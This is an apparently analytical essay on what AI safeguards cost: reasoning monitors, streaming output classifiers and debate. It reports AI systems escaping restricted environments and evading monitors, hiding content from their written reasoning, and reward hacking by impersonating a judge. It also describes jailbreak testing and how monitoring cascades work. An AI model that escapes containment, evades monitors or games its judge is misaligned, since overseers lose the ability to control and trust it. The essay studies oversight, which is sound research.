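It is hard to find anyone who argued that monitoring a reasoning model's written reasoning is nearly free, though this would be a natural assumption because the model writes its reasoning whether or not anyone monitors it. Baker and colleagues recommended reading the reasoning because it revealed far more than actions alone. The abstract of Korbak and colleagues' 2025 position paper makes no claim about cost.

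Baker and colleagues discussed cost as a threat to monitoring. They wrote that "tokens are expensive", so developers have a reason to shorten the reasoning or use designs that do more computation per token. Either change could make the model cheaper to run and leave a monitor with less to read. They had not yet found this to be a problem in practice.

The assumption would have been half right anyway. Monitoring doesn't add the cost of writing the reasoning, but the monitor does have to read it, often along with the task and the model's actions. The list-price method from the constitutional classifiers paper gives a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens of files and writes 10,000 tokens, mostly reasoning. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, this costs $0.21. The table shows how much different monitors would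 add at the December 2024 price for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Monitor | What it reads | What it writes | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Only the agent's own 10,000 tokens | Almost nothing | 14% |
| Sonnet | All 30,000 tokens | Almost nothing | 43% |
| Sonnet | All 30,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens of its own reasoning | 50% |
| Haiku | All 30,000 tokens | Almost nothing | 11% |
| Haiku | All 30,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens of its own reasoning | 13% |

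These figures are hypothetical and assume a single pass over a finished task. A monitor that checks each step as it happens may have to process parts of the text repeatedly, although caching would reduce the cost.

Developers also have a reason to choose the more expensive rows. In the December 2025 tests, OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better. Reasoning monitors also improved when they could think for longer, and they improved faster if they could see the monitored model's reasoning. Monitoring therefore has no single price, because a developer can nearly always catch more by spending more.

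### What the 20% pays for

OpenAI was monitoring many of its own agents before August 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review coding agents' actions and reasoning after each session. The system sent suspicious cases to people.

In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models for offensive cybersecurity skills when they got out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have a critical level of cyber capability. It explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

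Monitoring had focused on internal deployments of the most advanced models and on their largest reinforcement learning runs. It had not covered all training and inference in which models used tools, for example to run code or reach a network. The new rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they also cover every other use of the model with tools.

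The new monitoring system is a cascade in which activation classifiers (probes or similar detectors) check every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These investigators use progressively more compute and examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, gives a fuller description. It divides the system into activation probes, a model that reviews flagged activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation, after which people respond.

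OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these targets, up to an hour could pass between the first flag and the pause.

OpenAI put the overhead of this monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and said it varies substantially between workloads. The estimate comes from a system that was already running, so it is better evidence than a calculation from list prices. But it is not quite a production figure, because it concerns OpenAI's own research and not a product with outside users. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a company spokesperson as saying that customers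 would not be charged for it.

Monitoring takes less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing, but The Next Web notes that the company did not say how much of its computing it now monitors. If it monitored 30% at a 20% overhead, monitoring would add 6% to the total. The figure is also harder to estimate for reinforcement learning, which uses computing both to generate the model's attempts, which is inference, and to update the model. If generating attempts took half of a run's computing, a 20% overhead on that half would add 10% to the run.

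The 20% also covers much more than reading the reasoning. How it is divided can be estimated with the cascade formula from Anthropic's work on classifiers, assuming that the probes cost almost nothing. If later stages cost as much as the activity they review, a 20% overhead means that the probes escalate about a fifth of all activity. If a full investigation costs ten times as much as the original activity, the same overhead means that they escalate only 2%. In August OpenAI published neither the escalation rate nor the cost of each stage.

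Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for its newest constitutional classifiers is much lower than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's system has a broader task. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations with users for a few kinds of forbidden content. OpenAI's system has to detect unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, sometimes over a long series of actions that look innocent one at a time.

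Monitoring can delay training as well as use computing power. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended the monitoring. It's impossible to say how much of that delay was due to the monitoring. OpenAI also said its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but this refers to the security work, such as isolating programs from the internet, so those costs should not be counted as costs of monitoring a model's reasoning.

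### Did cost keep the earlier coverage narrow?

Nothing OpenAI has said shows that it did. The company explains that it concentrated on the workloads it considered most dangerous, where advanced models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

Cost plausibly contributed to the choice to start with the riskiest workloads. A company that could monitor everything for free would have little reason to concentrate on anything, and 20% of a large computing budget is a lot of money. The earlier monitor for coding agents was also a full reasoning model, and a developer could put cheap probes in front of such a model to cover more activity without multiplying the bill. But staff time, engineering work and the number of alerts that people can investigate could also explain the choice.

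The timing supports OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI widened the coverage after a serious incident and a warning about Astra's capabilities. It did not say that monitoring had become cheaper, and it described the cost it was accepting as "meaningful". The simplest interpretation is that OpenAI came to see the danger as greater and so became willing to accept a higher cost. A belief about cost may have influenced the original limits, but the public evidence is too thin to show that it did.

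### Is the same money buying less?

Monitoring written reasoning is useful only if the model writes down something relevant. In late 2026 several groups found that models were relying less on writing their reasoning down.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

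One test measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. The test shows what reasoning a monitor could miss, but it doesn't measure how often that happens, because a model that can solve such problems silently may still write its reasoning down.

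AISI also asked models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI had no figures for how often they do something similar in ordinary use. Even so, the result is less reassuring than the one OpenAI published in March 2026, which showed that models had poor control over their written reasoning. OpenAI called that "good news" for monitoring.

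A third result has attracted attention but is less informative about the value of reading the reasoning, because the monitor saw only the model's actions. In the weakest of AISI's simulated restricted environments, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused to try. If anything, the result makes other evidence, including the reasoning, more valuable.

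OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale them up.

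This conclusion is more pessimistic than OpenAI's eleven months earlier, when two large reinforcement learning runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. OpenAI had warned that two runs were little evidence and that much more training might change the result. The earlier study tested whether monitors could predict behavior, while the later one tested abilities that might eventually make such prediction harder.

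If better pretraining is a cause, the problem will be hard to avoid, because developers want better pretraining for almost every other purpose. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers more than once. If the report is right, Astra is an example of the designs Baker and colleagues had in mind when they listed cost as a pressure on readable reasoning, because it does more computation per token. That would not show that OpenAI chose the design to save money.

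OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored both the March 2025 paper and the November 2026 one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments on four open models in which monitoring failed even where the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. In a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex strongly affected the model's answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. This weakens some researchers' hope that monitoring would remain reliable on problems too hard for a model to solve silently, because a model that needs to write down some of its reasoning can still leave out other parts.

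These results affect how useful the 20% is more than how large it is. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a monitor detected 95% of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% from actions alone. If reasoning became completely uninformative, detection fell by that much and the bill stayed the same, each detected case would cost 58% more. The effect on OpenAI's system would probably differ because that system also uses probes and examines actions. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, although it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

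Developers might be able to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor through additional training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes one way to do this. If it works for the most advanced models, the main cost would come from developing each new model, rather than from extra compute for every answer. It would also mean training on the reasoning, which Baker and colleagues advised against when the goal was to satisfy a monitor that looks for misbehavior. They suggested that future training could instead reward reasoning for being complete or legible. A developer who tried this would need a way to tell whether the reasoning had become more informative or only looked that way.

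## Did fear of delay rule out slower and better checks?

Safeguards can make users wait as well as use developers' computing power. In chat products, concern about delay seems to have ruled out mainly one kind of check, which withholds the complete answer until a classifier has approved it. Developers still use other slow checks, but only on suspicious requests or after the user has the answer. The slower checks were also not always better.

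### Why a check on the finished answer takes so long

Most chat products stream a language model's answer, showing each token as the model writes it. The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. Suppose a model takes half a second to start and then writes 25 tokens a second. It finishes a 600-token answer, about the average length in Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai traffic, after about 24.5 seconds. With streaming, the user can start reading after half a second. If a classifier has to approve the whole answer first, the user waits 24.5 seconds plus the time the check takes.

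The speed of the check has little effect on the delay here. The user waits 24.6 seconds if the classifier takes a tenth of a second and 25.5 seconds if it takes a full second. Nearly all the delay comes from withholding the answer, so a developer who wants to keep streaming has to move the check.

OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for the Guardrails toolkit, presents outside developers with a choice between safety and speed. By default the toolkit finishes every check before it shows any output. Developers can switch on streaming, which is faster but may show users unsafe text before a check catches it.

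### Anthropic's token-by-token classifier

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues wrote that a practical safeguard must preserve both streaming and the time to first token. They gave user experience as the reason but cited no test of how long users would wait. They considered streaming especially important for chat and coding assistants.

Their output classifier therefore estimates after every token, from the text so far, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It keeps its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole answer each time.

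Streaming also affected how they trained the classifier. Once the system has stopped an answer, it can't take that decision back, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. But if training uses only the highest score, the classifier learns from just one token per answer, which can make training unstable. The researchers combined the two:

training score = (1 − w) × current token's score + w × highest score so far

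They started with w at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A streaming classifier has to judge an answer without seeing how it ends, which can make it less accurate. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, the larger text monitor missed many more harmful answers when it had to judge them as the model wrote. The monitor designed for streaming still caught nearly all of them, so good design can apparently prevent most of this loss of accuracy.

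### Did the blocking come too late?

A streaming classifier can correctly identify a harmful answer after the user has read the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 answers to synthetic jailbreak prompts, and their system blocked 96.7% of them. Where only the output classifier had caught the attack, they cut the answer off at the token that first crossed the threshold. They then used a language model to check whether each shortened answer was still harmful by comparing it with an answer from a model without safety training. It flagged 117 as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

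That is a low rate, but the 10,000 attempts include those that the input classifier blocked before any answer appeared. The paper doesn't give the number of answers that the output classifier had to stop. If it was 1,000, the output classifier was too late for 11.7% of them. The input classifier probably did most of the blocking, because adding the prototype's input classifier alone reduced the success rate from about 14% to 2% on a sample of prompts from human attackers. Late blocking also accounted for at least a quarter of the leaks, since only 330 attempts went unblocked.

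The test assumed that the text stops at exactly the right token. During the attacks on the prototype, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. At 25 tokens a second, that is about five seconds of text. One attacker's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error.

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues described a year later checks tokens in batches, so batch size also affects how much a user could see. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, they counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer. They acknowledged that this might underestimate how often attacks succeed.

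### How much delay does each arrangement add?

In their 2025 study of reused activations, Cunningham and colleagues explained which checks make users wait. A small separate classifier can read the prompt at the same time as the guarded model, so it need not delay the first token. Adding a question about harmfulness to the end of the prompt does delay it, because the guarded model has to process the extra text. A two-stage check delays only the few requests that reach the second stage. When checking answers, a separate classifier adds at least the time it needs to process the new text once, while a probe can work as the model writes.

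*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured several checks on prompts but gave no times in milliseconds. The last column shows how many harmful prompts each check caught when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

| Check | Graphics processor | Delay | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 50 ms | 99.6% |
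| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 74 ms | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 90 ms | 30.4% |
| Probe sharing the guarded model's computation | RTX 3070 Mobile | 4 ms | 79.7% |
| The same probe, running the model just for the check | RTX 3070 Mobile | 26 ms | 79.7% |

The probe ran on a less powerful laptop processor, but it also read much smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, so the ratio between 4 and 90 milliseconds is only a rough guide. On a busy server, a probe can add far more than 4 milliseconds. When Alfano and colleagues ran one on a processor shared with a 501-billion-parameter model, the median wait for the first token rose by 97 milliseconds.

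A longer delay doesn't guarantee a better check. Among the three separate classifiers, the fastest was the most accurate and the slowest was the least accurate. The ranking might change on harder attacks, because the prompts were short, in English and undisguised.

The next table applies these times to the 600-token answer. The second stage in this example is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check prompts this way, it wrote an average of 233 tokens. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists two companies that host a small safety model of this type. The first has a delay of 0.36 seconds and a speed of 212 tokens a second, and the second has a delay of 0.17 seconds and a speed of 603 tokens a second. Writing 233 tokens of reasoning would take about 1.5 seconds at the first company, which is the time used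 in the table, and about 0.6 seconds at the second.

| Arrangement | Check | Answer starts after | What a user could see before a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel with the prompt | Llama Guard 3 | 0.50 s | Nothing |
| Token by token | Probe | 0.50 s | The answer up to the flagged token |
| Token by token | Llama Guard 3 | 0.57 s | The answer up to the flagged token |
| Second stage for flagged prompts | Reasoning model | 0.50 s, or 2.0 s if flagged | Nothing |
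| Review after delivery | Any | 0.50 s | The whole answer |
| Finished answer, before display | Llama Guard 3 | 24.6 s | Nothing |

The token-by-token row for Llama Guard 3 is a simplification. The classifier needed 74 milliseconds to check a whole prompt, while the model being checked writes a token every 40 milliseconds. If each check took that long, the classifier would have to check about two tokens at a time to keep up. Reusing computations from earlier checks would probably make each one quicker.

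A second stage can be slow without adding much delay on average. Anthropic's probe sent 5.5% of requests to its second stage. If a probe sent the same share to the reasoning model, a 1.5-second check would add an average of about 80 milliseconds per request, close to the delay from running Llama Guard 3 before every prompt. But the few users with flagged requests would each wait the full 1.5 seconds, and most of them would be innocent. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the whole system would have refused only about 1% of the traffic that the probe escalated.

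### OpenAI's slower check

OpenAI has used a reasoning model in this role. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner and introduces two open models that work in a similar way. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI can therefore change the policy without training a new classifier. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict rules and uses a lot of compute for these checks, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks.

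OpenAI said that safety reasoning in its live products took up as much as 16% of "total compute" in some recent launches, but it did not say which launches or what the total covered. If the total includes the safety reasoning itself, the overhead on everything else was about 19%. This is close to the 20% that the company later gave for monitoring its own research, but the two systems do different jobs.

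OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that such checks take too much time and computing to run easily on all content. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should examine, which saves both. In some circumstances, it also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe. Running the check asynchronously saves no computing, and OpenAI gave low latency as the reason for it. This is good evidence that concern about delay changed when OpenAI ran the check, but OpenAI still used it.

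OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner while generating images and Sora 2 videos, and blocks unsafe results in real time. Users have to wait for these results anyway, which may make the delay easier to accept.

The evidence that Safety Reasoner is more accurate than a faster check is mixed. In an internal test that applied several policies to each item, Safety Reasoner got every label right for 52.2% of items, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 46.3% for the larger open model. OpenAI didn't include a small, fast classifier in this comparison. It also reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the open models. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that their trained Haiku classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than a prompted Sonnet that wrote out its reasoning.

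OpenAI has since made some users wait. According to *Safety checks*, its guide for developers, OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs more checks on a user who may be breaking its rules. The answer starts only if it passes. OpenAI describes this as a milder first step than blocking the user from its models. In 2026 the company began telling users about such delays. According to a help page, it warns users of Codex, its coding tool, that additional safety checks can take extra time, and offers them a faster but possibly less capable model. A later version of the page explains that the answer continues after the check if OpenAI can provide it safely. Neither version gives a typical wait time.

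Reviews done after an answer is delivered can take much longer than real-time checks. Anthropic's can outperform its real-time classifiers for that reason. OpenAI aims to raise alerts about its own research models within 30 minutes of the first flag. Such reviews can lead a company to ban an account or improve its classifiers, but they happen too late to stop the user from reading the answer.

### How long will people wait?

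*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes older research on computer use, which suggests that a response within about 0.1 seconds feels instant, a delay of up to about a second doesn't interrupt a person's thoughts, and attention drifts after about 10 seconds. By these thresholds, few people would notice the 50 to 90 milliseconds that a separate classifier needs, but a 24-second wait would be a serious problem.

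Tan and colleagues tested whether this still holds for chatbots. They had 240 people complete writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which started its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent or how much they trusted the answers. People rated the answers slightly less thoughtful after a 2-second wait (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). Some participants thought the model was using the time to think. Others, mostly in the slowest group, suspected a technical problem.

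The 20-second condition is fairly close to the wait for a finished-answer check, so the experiment by Tan and colleagues is some evidence that users could tolerate that wait. But the participants were paid, had no deadline, and had no faster chatbot to switch to. The shortest delay was 2 seconds, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a classifier that adds a tenth of a second.

*MemUse* (2026) followed 29 users of a chatbot over 1,270 sessions of real use and also found no significant correlation between delay and satisfaction. The longest wait was 34.3 seconds, but average delays differed by only about 1.3 seconds between the fastest and slowest versions of the system, so the study is a weak test of long waits.

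People seem less patient when talking to a virtual character. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays made people less engaged and less willing to interact again. Of 54 participants, 31 preferred the characters that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds.

No developer appears to have published a test of whether users leave when answers slow down before choosing how to arrange its safety checks. Anthropic made streaming a requirement more than a year before Tan and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically explored how delay affects people who use language models. Companies may have private data on this, since they can easily measure it. A published experiment could stream answers to one group of users, show another group only finished and checked answers, and compare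 how many in each group came back.

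## Was debate passed over because it costs too much?

Cost is probably not why developers passed over debate, judging by what they have published. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all mentioned that debate is expensive in some way, but they treat other problems as the main obstacles. For years models could not debate well enough, and later experiments gave mixed results.

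### The game and its three costs

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed a way to train models on questions whose answers people can't check unaided. Two models each give an answer and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

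"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because each reply disputes the previous one instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and weather.

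Debate has three costs: the judge's time, the computing the debaters use to find and write their arguments, and the extra work of training models to debate. A company would pay nearly all of this before release because, as Irving and colleagues point out, a trained model can give its answer without a debate. The cost of debate is therefore mostly what Leike calls a development tax.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported an experiment that used no language, because dialogue models were still far from human performance. Two game-playing programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed pixels from it to a judge, a small neural network. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels.

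### The judge's time

The original debate proposal didn't require a person to judge every debate. Irving and colleagues wrote that "human time is expensive" and, in the same paragraph, proposed using a model that predicts people's verdicts to judge most debates, as in ordinary training from human feedback. They expected this model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), repeats both the worry and the remedy.

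A well-designed debate can also give the judge less to do. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and she has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

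*Debate is efficient with your time* turns this idea into a general result about how many bits the judge has to read. (A bit is a single 0 or 1.) Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation. Bob either accepts them all or points to a step that he thinks is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step, and the two earlier results it depends on. Pointing to one step among many takes a number of bits equal to the logarithm, in base 2, of the number of steps. This gives

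bits read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a million steps the logarithm is about 20, so the judge reads at most about 23 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit.

The researchers conclude that an input of a million bits needs "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem, but this figure leaves out the constants. About 20 is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input, while the maximum depends on the length of the computation. If Alice has to write out a trillion steps, the maximum is still only about 43 queries.

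The count also leaves out everything the debaters do. Alice has to write out all million steps, and Bob has to find the wrong one.

Bits also don't convert easily into a judge's working hours. Twenty of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look, so the judge makes just one real decision. In the theorem, that decision is a check of a single logical operation, but in a debate about a research paper it might be whether a source is reliable, which could take all afternoon.

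*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies checking by a person who can make mistakes. A check that is easy for an algorithm can be hard for a person, and each additional check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects a claim after one failed check, a true claim has about a 67% chance of passing 20 checks.

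### The debaters' computing

The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, debate has a serious problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can use little computing to produce a long argument with a flaw that the honest debater would need far more computing to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If the honest debater lacks the computing power to find the flaw, the dishonest debater wins and training rewards the lie. The amount of computing that debaters need can therefore make the method fail, as well as make it expensive.

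Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed two solutions, one of which is doubly-efficient debate (2023). Its rules let an honest debater win using computation that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially more. But the method works only for a limited class of problems.

Prover-estimator debate (2025) covers more problems. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Making these estimates can be much easier than finding the false claim. The method works only if small errors in the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. It guarantees honest answers only on average, so some answers can still be wrong.

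Li and colleagues removed that last limitation in October 2026 with a simpler set of rules. Suppose Alice claims that most papers on a subject support her conclusion, citing 66 of the 99. If the majority is against her, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking one of them at random. If Alice cites only 50 papers, a single false one would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let Bob object that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses.

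Debate reduces the work even more when each smaller claim also has to be divided. Dividing each claim into 99 at three levels produces about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one in four chance of following the lie at each level, he catches it in one run out of 64 on average, and about 190 runs give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This is far less work than checking everything, but each run still ends with a verdict from the judge. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can do fundamentally better if the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

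Even if an honest debater has enough compute to win, training may not produce an honest debater. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play prover-estimator games. The agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

### Is a second model worth paying for?

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes consultancy as a stand-in for training from human feedback. In that talk's version, the consultant has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer.

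Early experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. In 2022, short debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports better results from longer debates, in which the debaters could quote the story and the judge could take part. Strong human debaters helped the judges, but GPT-4 debaters did not.

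Results for language models were still mixed in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge couldn't see the story being debated. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found weak effects or none when a weaker model judged tasks it could see in full. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge useful quotations, which wouldn't help a judge who already had all the evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a gain from training the debaters, which earlier attempts had not clearly achieved.

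*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debate, the strong model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. In consultancy, the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

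The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions and is 1 for a perfect judge. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and had no detectable effect for the other two. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The judges also became less likely to check the solution themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarize.

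Elasky and colleagues don't give token counts or prices, but the number of texts the strong model must write is a rough guide to cost. The table shows this number and the judge's scores on programming problems for one pair of models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The larger judge is the same model as the debaters.

| What the judge sees | Texts from the strong model | Small judge | Small judge, simpler instructions | Larger judge |
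|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 1 | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 3 | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Solution and one critique | 2 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 6 | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

A full debate requires twice as many texts as consultancy, but a single critique works as well as the full debate with fewer texts. The texts vary in length, so these counts only roughly compare the computing required. Still, they suggest that the exchange of arguments, the part of debate that uses the most computing, is unnecessary when the aim is one verdict. The exchange might still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test.

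More computing alone doesn't explain the benefit. When two consultants each defended their own solution, the judge's score hardly changed for this pair of models and fell for another pair.

There are also simpler ways to improve the judge. For this pair, rewriting the judge's instructions reduced debate's advantage over consultancy from 14 points to about 7, at almost no cost. Using the larger judge alone reduced it to about 3. With both changes, the remaining advantage was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A developer with a good judge may therefore have little reason to use debate, regardless of its cost.

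It is less clear how to predict when debate will help. In May 2026 the researchers attributed the benefit to the critic being better than the judge, and found that the judge's own ability didn't explain which pairs of models benefited. In June they added a set of math problems and rewrote their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which now attributes the benefit to the judge being above a certain level of ability. With so few pairs, either explanation could be wrong.

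### What debate adds to the training bill

In August 2026, Google DeepMind researchers tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary AI feedback, the judge read each solution and decided the reward. In debate, the model also learned to play a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

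Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge gave higher rewards. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between that model and the one trained without a critic.

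Two percentage points is a small improvement, but the stability may be more valuable. On a task with no answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop ordinary training.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate was more expensive. It took more training steps to reach peak accuracy, partly because they cut the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) to a quarter to keep training stable. Only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the rest trained the critic. If progress were proportional to the learning rate and to the share of the batch used for problem solving, debate would need eight times as many steps. Progress is rarely that predictable, and the researchers don't give the actual ratio. Debate also requires more complicated software, and using separate models for the two roles would double the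 memory required.

This extra cost is hard to compare with the cost of ordinary AI feedback because the two methods produce different results. Spending more on the ordinary method would have made the model less accurate.

The researchers were more concerned about the critic. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long texts. They solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also made it harder for the critic to explain subtle mistakes. They think that without such restrictions, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

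Letting the solver reply to the critic improved accuracy with a weaker judge, but in preliminary tests the extra round gave no benefit with the standard judge. A developer may therefore be able to use a weaker, cheaper judge by paying for longer debates, though Kenton and colleagues don't report whether this costs less overall.

### Developers' own reasons

In its 2018 announcement, *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI hoped that debate or something similar could "eventually" help train systems for tasks beyond human ability. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear or fail to understand the arguments, and that training might not find good strategies. They also considered whether debate would make models weaker, since they wanted safe methods to compete with unsafe ones. They didn't present the cost of training as a reason to reject the method.

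Anthropic's most detailed account is Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. It describes reinforcement learning as "expensive and time-consuming", which was why the company first tested debate without training any models. This is direct evidence that cost influenced the order of the experiments. The results were good enough that Anthropic went on to train models anyway.

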